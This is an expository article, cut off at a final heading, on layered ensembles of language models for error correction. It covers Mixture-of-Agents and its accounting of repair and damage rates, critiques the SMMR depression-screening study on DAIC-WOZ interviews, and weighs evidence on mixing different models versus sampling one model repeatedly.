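# Layered ensembles of language models for error correction: aggregation, stopping rules and the evidence

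## What a layered ensemble is and how error correction is measured

In a layered ensemble, several large language models answer the same question, and further models read those answers and write a final one. A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written prompt. Even the best models make arithmetic errors, invent facts and misread instructions. Developers run more than one mainly because different models do not always make the same mistakes. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes several points at which developers can combine models. They can route each question to one suitable model, merge the models' output word by word, or combine complete answers. Layered ensembles combine complete answers, so they can use any model that accepts a prompt and returns text.

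### One question through a small pipeline

Suppose three models separately answer the question of how many pens are in 17 boxes of 24. Two give the right answer, 408, while the third makes a mistake multiplying 17 by 4 and answers 398. Each is a proposer, meaning a model that answers the question and whose answer goes on to a later model. Together, the three form a layer, which is one round of models working in parallel.

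In the second layer, three models (possibly the same three) each receive the original question and all three answers, and each answers again. Suppose the model that wrote 398 now writes 408, but one of the others adopts the faulty working and switches from 408 to 398. A final model reads these three answers and writes 408, which goes to the user. This final model is an aggregator, a model that reads several answers and produces one. The second-layer models are also aggregators, as well as proposers for the final model.

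A simpler final step would be selection, which returns one of the three existing answers. A few lines of code could pick the most common answer, or a model could rank the three and return the highest-ranked one. Synthesis writes a new answer, which may match none of the inputs. This can help even when every input is wrong. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) includes an example in which Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, made calculation errors in all its sampled solutions to a competition mathematics problem, then produced the right answer when given those failed attempts. However, an aggregator that writes a new answer can also get it wrong when every proposal was right.

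Selection can work with a single model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that samples many answers to the same question from one model, with some randomness, and selects the most common. Sampling 40 answers per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The method needs answers that a program can match and count, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters but not essays.

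### The Mixture-of-Agents design

The usual reference point for layered ensembles is Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, put forward in June 2024. Researchers were still treating it as the standard structure two years later. Every model in a layer receives the same text and writes an answer. The pipeline then places all the answers in a fixed prompt, attaches the user's original question, and sends the result to every model in the next layer. In symbols:

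yᵢ = ⊕[Aᵢ,₁(xᵢ), …, Aᵢ,ₙ(xᵢ)] + x₁, and xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ

Here xᵢ is the text that enters layer i, x₁ is the original question, and Aᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ) is the answer of the j-th of the n models in that layer. ⊕ stands for inserting the answers into the prompt, and + for joining texts end to end. The last layer needs only one model, whose answer is the output. Under this equation, each layer after the first receives only the original question and the previous layer's answers. If a good answer from the first layer is not reflected in the second layer's answers, the third layer can recover it only by working it out again.

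The fixed prompt, called "Aggregate-and-Synthesize" in the paper, instructs the model to combine a set of responses from various models into a single high-quality response. It also warns that some of the information may be biased or incorrect, and tells the model to evaluate the responses critically rather than merely copy them. It does not indicate which responses are right or which proposers are usually reliable, so any correction depends on the model's own judgement. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) uses a version of this prompt as a baseline, adapted to questions with a definite final answer.

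Authors count layers differently. In the original design, the final aggregator is the last layer, so a "three-layer" pipeline has two rounds of several models followed by a single model. *ReM-MoA* (Ping, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) counts the final aggregator separately, so the same pipeline has two layers in its notation. Comparing results on depth therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

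A builder also has to choose the models, the aggregator and the number of layers. The builder should make these choices using a validation set, which is a set of questions with known answers kept apart from the final test. Otherwise the builder may pick settings that happen to suit the test questions, and the reported score will overstate the pipeline's performance. For open-ended tasks, a judge's scores can stand in for known answers. In the conference version of their paper, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for a good mix of proposers with 100 validation questions, half from AlpacaEval and half from Arena-Hard. They reported results on the same two benchmarks, which weakens the separation between validation and test unless the sampled questions were left out of the final score.

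### Why more models might mean fewer errors

A majority vote among models can be right more often than any one of them. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one model's mistake on a question makes the others no more likely to fail on it. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and the error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%. With five such models, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

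This is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choosing between two options are independent, equally competent and right more than half the time, their majority becomes more reliable as more voters join, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The guarantee can fail if any of these conditions is not met. If three independent models are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Unequal competence can also be a problem, as *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) shows for a strong model voting with two weaker ones. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, less often than the strong model alone.

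Independence is the most doubtful of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of framing the problem, correlate votes even when no voter influences another. Language models plausibly have many common causes, including overlapping training text. If all three models fail on exactly the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time and the extra models contribute nothing. Evidence from real models is discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

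The calculation also describes a vote among independent answers. A layered ensemble deliberately gives up this independence from the second layer onward, where each model reads what the others wrote. Whether that reading helps is an empirical question that requires a different kind of measurement.

### Repair and damage

A layer can change the score only by turning wrong answers into right ones or right answers into wrong ones. The repair rate r is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate d is the share of right answers that become wrong.

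Let a be the accuracy before the layer. Of the right answers, a fraction 1 − d survive, which contributes a(1 − d) to the new accuracy. Of the wrong answers, which make up 1 − a of the total, a fraction r become right, which contributes (1 − a)r. Hence:

accuracy after the layer = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that this is exact accounting, not a model of behaviour. It holds for any set of questions, provided the same right-or-wrong rule applies before and after.

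Suppose a pipeline answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the next layer has a repair rate of 40% and a damage rate of 5%. The layer repairs 80 of the 200 wrong answers and damages 40 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. If the pipeline instead starts at 95% accuracy, the same layer, with the same rates, has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to damage. It repairs 2% of all answers and damages 4.75%, so accuracy falls to 92.25%.

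A layer improves accuracy only if r is greater than d × a/(1 − a), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects, d is the share of correct answers it makes wrong, and a is the starting accuracy. The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 when accuracy starts at 75% and 19 when it starts at 95%. At 95%, a layer that makes more than 1 in 19 correct answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one. This matters for current systems, which already answer most questions correctly on many benchmarks.

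The two rates can vary widely across measured cases. Reitich gave one small model another's worked solution to each of 500 arithmetic problems, then reversed the roles. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers without outside help.

| Reading or revising model | Accuracy before | Repaired (r) | Damaged (d) | Accuracy after | Source |
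|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, reading Mistral's solution | 83.8% | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 67.4% | Reitich |
| Mistral, reading Llama 3.2's solution | 34.6% | 263 of 327 (80.4%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) | 85.2% | Reitich |
| Llama-3.1-8B, revising its own answers (GSM8K) | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 43.0% | Zhang |
| Llama-3.1-70B, revising its own answers (BoolQ, yes/no reading questions) | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | 88.2% | Zhang |

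The two Llama-3.1 models had the same repair rate, and the larger one did far less damage. The larger one still lost accuracy, while the smaller one gained 25.5 points, because the larger one started with much higher accuracy and so had fewer errors to repair.

These models are small or superseded, but newer ones can also be led away from right answers. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, as readers of another model's draft. Of 2,667 cases that the readers could solve unaided, the draft led them to a wrong answer in 297, or 11.1%, and in one combination of model and benchmark the figure was 32%. The same drafts also corrected answers that the readers would have got wrong. The drafts came mainly from the much older GPT-4o mini, so a pipeline with stronger proposers should have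 fewer such reversals. When the paper compared four draft-writing models, the number of reversals fell as the writer improved but did not reach zero.

A higher score therefore does not, by itself, show which errors a layer corrected. In the pen example, the second layer repaired one answer and damaged another, so its score stayed at two out of three. Published gains are ambiguous in the same way. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Wang and colleagues report that Qwen1.5-110B scored 50% alone and 57% as the aggregator of six models' answers. That gain is consistent with a repair rate of 14% and no damage, but also with a repair rate of 54% and a damage rate of 40%, which would describe a far more erratic system. Only a record of each answer before and after the layer can distinguish the two. Such a record also shows what *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*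 (2026) calls miscorrection, the replacement of one wrong answer by a different wrong answer, which does not change accuracy.

When a layer receives several answers at once, there is no single earlier answer to use as the starting point. An assessor might compare the aggregator's output with the proposers' majority answer, the best proposer's answer, or the answer the aggregator model would have given alone. Each choice gives different values of r and d, so anyone reporting either rate should name the starting point used.

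### Open-ended answers and the length-controlled win rate

Measuring repair and damage rates requires a rule for marking each answer right or wrong. Mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions come with an answer key, and a program can run tests on computer code. Open-ended tasks, such as a request for travel advice, have no answer key, so researchers often use a judge model, which compares two answers and picks one.

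AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind the best-known Mixture-of-Agents results, has 805 instructions typical of what users ask. The tested system and a fixed baseline, a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023, each answer every instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that it prefers the tested system's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a system rated equal to the baseline scores 50%.

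Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they used a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. This correction narrowed the range in the verbosity test to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

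The correction only partly removes length bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by asking it for different lengths. The regression also doesn't correct other known biases, such as a judge's preference for its own output. Even so, length control reduced the win rate of one layered ensemble, Mixture-of-Agents with GPT-4o as its final aggregator, from 78.7% to 65.7%. The version built only from open models scored 65.1% with length control, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o alone, the leading single model at the time.

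These percentages measure preference, not accuracy, and an answer can win without correcting any error. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to become an author. The judge gave the six proposers' answers preference scores between 0 and 0.16. The aggregator merged their lists of steps into a longer list, which scored 0.33.

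## How Stacked Multi-Model Reasoning works and what its tests found

Stacked Multi-Model Reasoning (SMMR) combines parallel proposers, reconciling layers and a final aggregator with a rule for when to stop adding layers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Multi-Expert Framework for Long-Context Mental Health Assessments*, built it to estimate the severity of a person's depression from a long interview transcript. They expected a single model to miss or invent details, and hoped that other models would catch some of the errors.

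### The algorithm and its prompt

The algorithm takes a transcript X, a set of models for each layer, and the number of layers, n. As in Mixture-of-Agents, the models in the first layer work separately, and those in each middle layer read all the previous layer's assessments and write new ones. In the last layer a single model M*, which the builder picks for its reliability on long texts, writes the final assessment. With Mₖ,ⱼ for the j-th model in layer k, m for the number of models in a layer (which can vary), and Rₖ for the set of that layer's outputs:

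R₁ = {M₁,₁(X), …, M₁,ₘ(X)}

Rₖ = {Mₖ,₁(Rₖ₋₁), …, Mₖ,ₘ(Rₖ₋₁)} for k = 2, …, n − 1

final output = M*(Rₙ₋₁)

In these formulas only the first layer receives the transcript, but the prompt that Tang and colleagues printed contains both the transcript and three earlier assessments. Without the transcript, a model can only compare the assessments with one another and cannot check them against what the person said.

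The prompt instructs the model to simulate an assessment and lists eight symptoms to score. It then provides the transcript and the results of a first, second and third model. The model must analyse these results, "consider the reasons for any variations" and give its own assessment. The prompt doesn't identify the three models or indicate how reliable they are. The model must give the total score before a short explanation, so the explanation can't influence the score. The length limits conflict, because one line allows 600 tokens (words or parts of words) for the explanation and the next allows 100 for the whole reply.

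The paper's text describes a stopping rule that its pseudocode omits. After each layer, SMMR measures performance with metrics such as accuracy or mean error, and adds another layer only if the improvement over the previous layer exceeds a threshold δ. When it stops, it uses the output of the layer with the best score. For example, if δ is 2 percentage points of accuracy and layers 2, 3 and 4 score 74%, 78% and 79%, SMMR stops after layer 4 because the last gain was only one point. It still uses layer 4's output, because that layer scored highest.

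Scoring a layer requires known answers, so a builder can use the rule to fix the depth of a pipeline but not to decide how many layers a new patient's interview needs. The paper also does not explain how to turn the three assessments from a three-model layer into one score, or what to do when one metric improves and another gets worse, as happened in the tests.

### Results on the depression interviews

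The main test used DAIC-WOZ, a set of 187 labelled interviews for research on psychological distress. An animated character, controlled remotely by a human operator, asks the questions. The labels come from the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8), on which people report how often in the past two weeks they have had problems such as low mood, poor sleep or lack of energy. Each item scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 24. A total of 10 or more is a positive screen for depression. An answer in the test therefore counts as correct if it agrees with the person's own report, rather than with a psychiatrist's diagnosis.

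*New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (Tang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the SMMR work, reports a split of 105 interviews for training, 35 for validation and 47 for testing. Fourteen of the 47 people in the test split screened positive. With SMMR, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on that split rose from 0.55 to 0.76, and its mean error on the PHQ-8 scale fell from 6.04 points to 4.22. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.80, but its mean error grew from 3.21 to 3.76. Newer models have since replaced both models.

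Tang and colleagues published rates rather than counts, but the counts below reproduce every classification rate they gave for the test split. The pipeline's rates fit 46 interviews better than 47, which suggests that one interview is missing from its results.

| Test split | Correct | Positive screens found (of 14) | False alarms | Mean PHQ-8 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo alone | 26 of 47 | 14 | 21 | 6.04 |
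| GPT-3.5-turbo with SMMR | 35 of 46 | 13 | 10 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4-turbo alone | 36 of 47 | 11 | 8 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4-turbo with SMMR | 37 of 46 | 13 | 8 | 3.76 |

GPT-3.5-turbo alone flagged 35 of the 47 people as depressed. A program that flagged nobody would have been useless for screening, but it would have classified more people correctly (33). SMMR cut the false alarms by about half, but it missed one person whom the model alone had caught, so it damaged at least one correct answer. The full repair and damage rates are unknown because the paper doesn't report individual answers before and after SMMR.

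GPT-3.5-turbo's nine extra correct interviews are unlikely to be luck, since it improved by similar amounts on the other splits (from 0.51 to 0.69 in training and from 0.60 to 0.80 in validation). SMMR does not train any model, so the training split serves as more test data. GPT-4-turbo gained only one correct interview on the test split and none on the validation split, where it was right on 29 of 35 with and without SMMR. With 47 interviews, an accuracy near 77% has a standard error of about six points, and the paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Finding two more of the 14 positive screens would be valuable in a clinic if the result held up, but two people are too small a sample to show whether it would.

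Accuracy can rise while the mean error gets worse because accuracy depends only on whether an estimate falls on the correct side of 10. If a person's true score is 4 and the estimate moves from 5 to 9, the screening decision is still right, but the error grows from one point to five. GPT-4-turbo with SMMR was therefore slightly better at deciding whom to flag and worse at judging severity. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of consistent improvement, which covers PHQ-8 error too. On the training split, GPT-4-turbo's mean error barely changed (3.32 to 3.33), and on the validation split it fell slightly, from 2.54 to 2.43.

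### Results on the case studies

Tang and colleagues also collected 48 psychiatric cases (42 descriptions and six conversations) from textbooks and clinical literature. The models had to decide whether the person had a mental health problem and then name the disorder. GPT-4-turbo graded the named disorders on a 10-point scale, according to *SouLLMate* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group with the same results.

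| Model | Valid outputs, alone → SMMR | Accuracy, alone → SMMR | Average disorder grade, alone → SMMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98% → 100% | 0.91 → 0.93 | 6.66 → 7.03 |
| GPT-4o | 92% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.93 | 6.97 → 6.85 |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 0.92 → 0.91 | 7.02 → 7.40 |

Each case accounts for about two points of accuracy, so each of the three changes amounts to roughly one case. The disorder grades had a standard deviation of about three points across cases, so shifts of less than 0.4 in the average are hard to tell from chance.

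SMMR's clearest benefit is that every case received a usable answer. GPT-4o's accuracy appeared to fall with SMMR, but the number of correct answers may have risen. If the reported accuracy covers only valid outputs, which the paper does not specify, GPT-4o was right on about 42 of 44 answers alone and about 45 of 48 with SMMR. The paper does not test the cheaper remedy of resending failed requests to one model.

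The cases are a weak test of detection. They come from psychiatric literature, and the published scores are close to what one would expect if every case involved a disorder. If so, a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The reference answers are also open to doubt. In the one case the paper prints, about a soldier who drank mouthwash for its alcohol, the reference conclusion contains an acknowledgment that the text gives no explicit diagnosis, followed by possible ones.

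### Other explanations for GPT-3.5-turbo's gain

GPT-3.5-turbo's large improvement on the interviews may have come from error correction among equally capable models, or from having better answers than its own in the prompt. The paper does not name the three models whose assessments filled the prompt, or make clear whether "GPT-3.5-turbo with SMMR" used that model throughout or only at the end. A pilot with a small local Mistral model produced mostly invalid outputs, so the study used only GPT models. If GPT-4-turbo was one of the three, GPT-3.5-turbo could have reached 0.77 by copying its answers, which is close to the 0.76 it did reach. In Reitich's experiment, a small model improved similarly once it had access to a stronger model's solutions.

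Another experiment in Tang's dissertation shows how far a supplied assessment can move a model's estimate. GPT-4o first estimated PHQ-8 scores from the test interviews, with a mean error of 3.45 points after a detailed breakdown. It then received each person's true score, presented as another evaluator's rating, and had to agree or disagree. Its mean error fell to 1.29. In one sample output, however, the group's custom version of GPT-4 kept its estimate of 10 and rejected the recorded score of 5. On average, the supplied score strongly influenced the estimates, which helps when the score is right and would presumably hurt when it is wrong. Tang and colleagues report no test in which GPT-3.5-turbo received three of its own assessments, which would have separated this effect from any benefit of reconsidering.

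The wording of the prompt offers a simpler explanation. Guo and colleagues tried three prompts on the whole interview set, and GPT-3.5-turbo alone had accuracies of 0.76, 0.54 and 0.77. They used the second prompt in the SMMR experiments and called it the best of the three. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo their lowest mean errors, but it was the worst prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo. Averaged over the three splits, weighted by size, GPT-3.5-turbo with SMMR had an accuracy of about 0.73 and a mean error of about 4.0. The same model did better with the first prompt and no ensemble, with an accuracy of 0.76 and a mean error of 3.69.

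A single call also rivals the GPT-4-turbo pipeline. The pipeline averages about 0.80 over the splits, with a mean error of 3.27, while a single call to GPT-4o with SMMR's prompt scored 0.80, with a mean error of 2.92. These single-call results are somewhat inflated because the best prompt or model was chosen after seeing the results. Even so, one model can do better than the published baselines, and a single call costs much less than a pipeline that needs at least four.

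A third possibility is that the pipeline mostly corrected for models scoring people too high. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) tested 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method on interviews from the same collection. The number of people a combination flagged depended almost entirely on its average over-rating. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked people about equally well, but in typical configurations Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral would flag 80. Lin then used 40 labelled participants to reset each cut-off so that the share flagged matched the share with positive screens. This raised accuracy from 61% to 75% without an ensemble.

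That resembles the result for GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave 11 fewer false alarms and one fewer correct flag. Lin tested open models, so the comparison is indirect. But SMMR's stopping rule already needs labelled interviews, and a builder could use the same interviews to move the cut-off. Lin also measured how much voting adds after the cut-offs are corrected. A majority vote of recalibrated raters reached 78%, compared with 75% for a single recalibrated rater. In a second set of interviews, the figures were 80% and 75%.

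Tang reports even higher scores for a single model on the same 47 test interviews. A custom version of GPT-4 rated how likely each person was to have a mental disorder on a scale from 1 to 7. It was right on 40 of the 47 people with no background material, and on 45 when given diagnostic manuals, a description of the data and the training set. The comparison favours the custom model because the researchers chose its cut-off of 5 by looking at accuracy on the whole collection, including the test interviews. Rating the likelihood of a disorder is also a different task from estimating a PHQ-8 score. Even so, the gap is large enough to make SMMR's 37 of 46 look unremarkable.

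### The stopping rule remains untested

The published results do not show whether the stopping rule helps. Tang and colleagues do not report the threshold δ, the number of layers they used, each layer's score, or how a pipeline of fixed depth would have performed. Without these details, a builder could not reproduce the rule or judge whether a different threshold would have worked better.

In October 2024, Guo and colleagues published SMMR results for an algorithm with at least three layers and no stopping rule. Their description three months later included a stopping rule, but the figures were exactly the same. The group may have used the rule from the start and left it out of the first description. Either way, the figures are not evidence that the rule helped. Tang's dissertation of May 2026 repeats the rule and the results without supplying the missing details.

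It is also unclear which labelled interviews the group used to pick the best layer. If they came from the training or validation split, the test scores are a fair measure. If the group chose the layer with the best test score, the reported accuracy is partly luck. With three equally good layers and independent errors, choosing this way would raise the reported accuracy by about five points on 47 interviews. The real effect should be smaller because later layers read earlier ones, but it could still explain GPT-4-turbo's whole gain of three points, though hardly GPT-3.5-turbo's gain of 21.

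In the validation results, SMMR left GPT-4-turbo's accuracy at 0.83 but raised its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.75 to 0.79. The choice of metric could therefore also affect whether a builder uses the pipeline.

### The authors' limitations and later work

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only commercial GPT models and that their results may not carry over to open ones. They also cite the scarcity of mental health data, the computation needed to run layers one after another, and the difficulty of explaining how the pipeline settles disagreements. They call for clinical validation and prospective studies before anyone relies on it. They claim that SMMR reduces hallucinations, or invented details, but they did not count these in the models' explanations. They measured agreement with questionnaire scores and diagnoses instead, and they do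 not list this gap among the limitations.

Most of the follow-up work comes from the same group, and no independent replication appears to exist. In a dissertation, Tang proposes that campus mental health services use SMMR to examine long interviews more closely after a less resource-intensive tool has flagged a concern, but warns that the many model calls may strain a university's computing resources. *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (2026) reports that a different pipeline of several models beat single-agent approaches on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. This supports the general idea of combining models, but not SMMR's particular layers or stopping rule.

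The task remains difficult for newer models. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) reports a macro-F1 of 0.76 for GPT-5.5 with four worked examples in its prompt. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for depressed and non-depressed people. The result is for the collection's development split, the 35 interviews that Tang and colleagues used for validation. They had reported 0.81 for the much older GPT-4-turbo alone and 0.82 with SMMR. The best specialised system reached 0.90.

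## Choosing the models for the first layer

A builder with six places in the first layer can fill them with six different models or sample the best available model six times. Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes, but most of them will be weaker than the best one. Sampling the best model repeatedly avoids using weaker models, but the answers then differ only because of randomness in sampling. Some researchers have reported better results from mixing models, and others from repeating the best one. The difference in quality between the repeated model and the others explains much of this disagreement.

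### Evidence for mixing different models

Wang and colleagues made the original case for mixing different models in 2024. With Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the aggregator, six different open models reached a length-controlled win rate of 61.3% on AlpacaEval, against 56.7% for six samples of one model. Mixing also scored higher with three proposers (58.0% to 56.1%) and with two (58.8% to 54.5%). Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

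The repeated model was probably Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, since the pipeline scored exactly 56.7% with Qwen as the only proposer in a separate test. Another of the six models, WizardLM-8x22B, scored 51.3% alone, compared with Qwen's 43.9%. With WizardLM as the only proposer, the pipeline reached 63.8%, higher than with the six-model mix. A model's own score is an imperfect guide to its value as a proposer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored only 34.4% alone, but the pipeline reached 60.6% with it as the only proposer, compared with 56.7% for Qwen.

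*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) makes a more recent argument for mixing models. Liu sampled 12 solutions to each problem from Qwen3-235B and compared ways of picking one. The baseline was self-consistency over those 12. For the alternative, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 formed a panel. Each solved the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions or one another's work. Liu then picked the solution from the 12 whose answer had the most support on the panel.

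The panel's choice was more accurate on all seven benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems. It rose by between 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points on GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

This comparison does not isolate the benefit of variety, because some panel members were stronger than the repeated model. When Liu simply took the panel's majority answer, it was right on 70% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 43% for 32 samples of Qwen3-235B. But removing either Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the panel's accuracy to 77%, while removing either Claude or Kimi cut it to 50%. Repeating one of the more useful members might have closed much of the gap.

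Liu also ran a fairer test, which held the members' average accuracy equal. It compared votes among different models drawn from the four with votes among repeated samples of a single model, averaged over the same four. Mixing models raised accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but the change on AIME 2025 and GPQA was between −0.8 and 3.6 points. The large gain therefore comes from 30 problems. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. A builder with a validation set can find out which member is strongest, although Liu argues that users rarely know this in advance.

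### Evidence for repeating the best model

Li, Lin and colleagues proposed Self-MoA in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026). Self-MoA keeps the Mixture-of-Agents prompt but gives the aggregator several samples from the single best model. Using the same six models and aggregator as Wang and colleagues' 2024 study, they found that six samples of WizardLM scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 59.1% for the six-model mix, a 6.6-point advantage. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because it was 2.5 points in Wang and colleagues' own results for almost the same comparison (63.8% and 61.3%).

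The test conditions also favoured repeating WizardLM. It scored 53.1% alone and the next best model scored 43.9%, so each time another model took its place, the average quality of the proposals fell sharply.

Li and colleagues then ran tests on tasks with definite answers, using three small models with different specialities: Qwen2-7B-Instruct for general knowledge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct for code and Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct for mathematics. They tried 13 ways of dividing six places among these models. The benchmarks were a corrected version of MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), CRUX (predicting the inputs and outputs of short Python functions) and MATH.

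| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixes | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Repeated samples of the best model, Qwen2-7B as aggregator | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Repeated samples of the best model, same model as aggregator | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Repeating the best model beat every mix on every benchmark. Li and colleagues put the average advantage at 3.8 points, but they compared one fixed mix with a Self-MoA pipeline that changes its proposer and aggregator for each task. The advantage falls to about 1.6 points if the mix can also change with the task and both use Qwen2-7B as the aggregator. The mathematics results are another reason for caution, because a single answer from the specialist model was right 69.6% of the time and aggregating several of its answers added at most 0.2 points.

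The 3.8-point advantage also depends on knowing the type of each question. Li and colleagues simulated a system without that knowledge by averaging scores over the three benchmarks and repeating DeepSeek-Coder, the best model overall. Six samples from it averaged 59.7%, while the best mix, with three samples each from the mathematics and code models, averaged 60.0%. That difference is negligible in practice, especially since the mix was the best of 13. A builder who can identify the type of question may do better to repeat the best model for each type. Mixing specialist models has more chance of helping when a system receives several types of question and can't tell them apart.

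### Quality accounts for much of the conflict

To separate the effects of quality and variety, Li and colleagues ran around 70 combinations of models and sampling temperatures on each benchmark. (A higher temperature makes sampling more random.) They then fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ

where t is the pipeline's accuracy, q is the average accuracy of the six proposers and d is the diversity of their answers. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct answers a set contains. They also put q and d on a common scale, so α and β give the change in accuracy that accompanies a rise of one standard deviation in each.

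| Benchmark | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 0.77 |
| CRUX | 4.5 points | 1.4 points | 0.69 |
| MATH | 4.7 points | 2.8 points | 0.76 |

Quality mattered more than diversity on all three benchmarks, but diversity also helped when quality stayed the same. The coefficients don't show how much diversity would make up for lower quality in general, because a standard deviation here reflects the spread among mixes of three particular small models. The average is also a crude measure of quality. On MMLU, giving more weight to the stronger proposers raised R² to 0.90, as expected if the aggregator relied more on the better answers. On MATH, where the aggregator was weak, the same change made the fit worse.

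In another of their experiments that fits this pattern, they aggregated 30 samples from Qwen2-7B on MMLU and then added answers from a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen2-7B, raised accuracy by around 2%. Adding DeepSeek-Coder, which was about 5% less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5%. However, mixing two equally accurate models does not always beat sampling from only one of them. With Qwen2-7B as the aggregator, three samples each from Qwen2-7B and Llama scored 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six samples from Qwen2-7B and 71.3% for six from Llama. The all-Llama version still combined two models, since Qwen aggregated Llama's answers.

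Ensembles of newer models also depend on the quality of their members. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested simple majority voting in all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, which ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-5-nano and Llama-4-Maverick. Two weaker models can outvote a strong one, and on average the vote was 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and two points less accurate on a set of easier questions.

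Chen then narrowed the pool to six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, and compared three answers from different models with three samples of the single best model. The different models scored 2.7 points higher on average, with a margin of 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 random divisions of the samples. Repeated samples of one model were much more likely to fail on the same questions than different models were, which would explain the advantage. The six models were only roughly matched, with accuracies up to 12.5 points apart, so near-equality may be enough for a mix of models to help.

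The evidence for this gain is much weaker than the evidence for the loss with unequal models. The gain fell to 2.0 points on MATH-500 and was also smaller with another way of combining the answers, and neither result was statistically significant. Chen describes the benefit as supported in one setting rather than established.

Chen's figures also cast doubt on some of Liu's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 85% on Chen's sample of MMLU-Pro, while Liu's four-model panel, which included it, scored 46%. A gap this large suggests that Liu's prompts or grading lost many correct answers. Liu graded both sides of the comparison the same way, so the grading need not have favoured either, but the MMLU-Pro result deserves little weight.

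### Testing each model as part of the group

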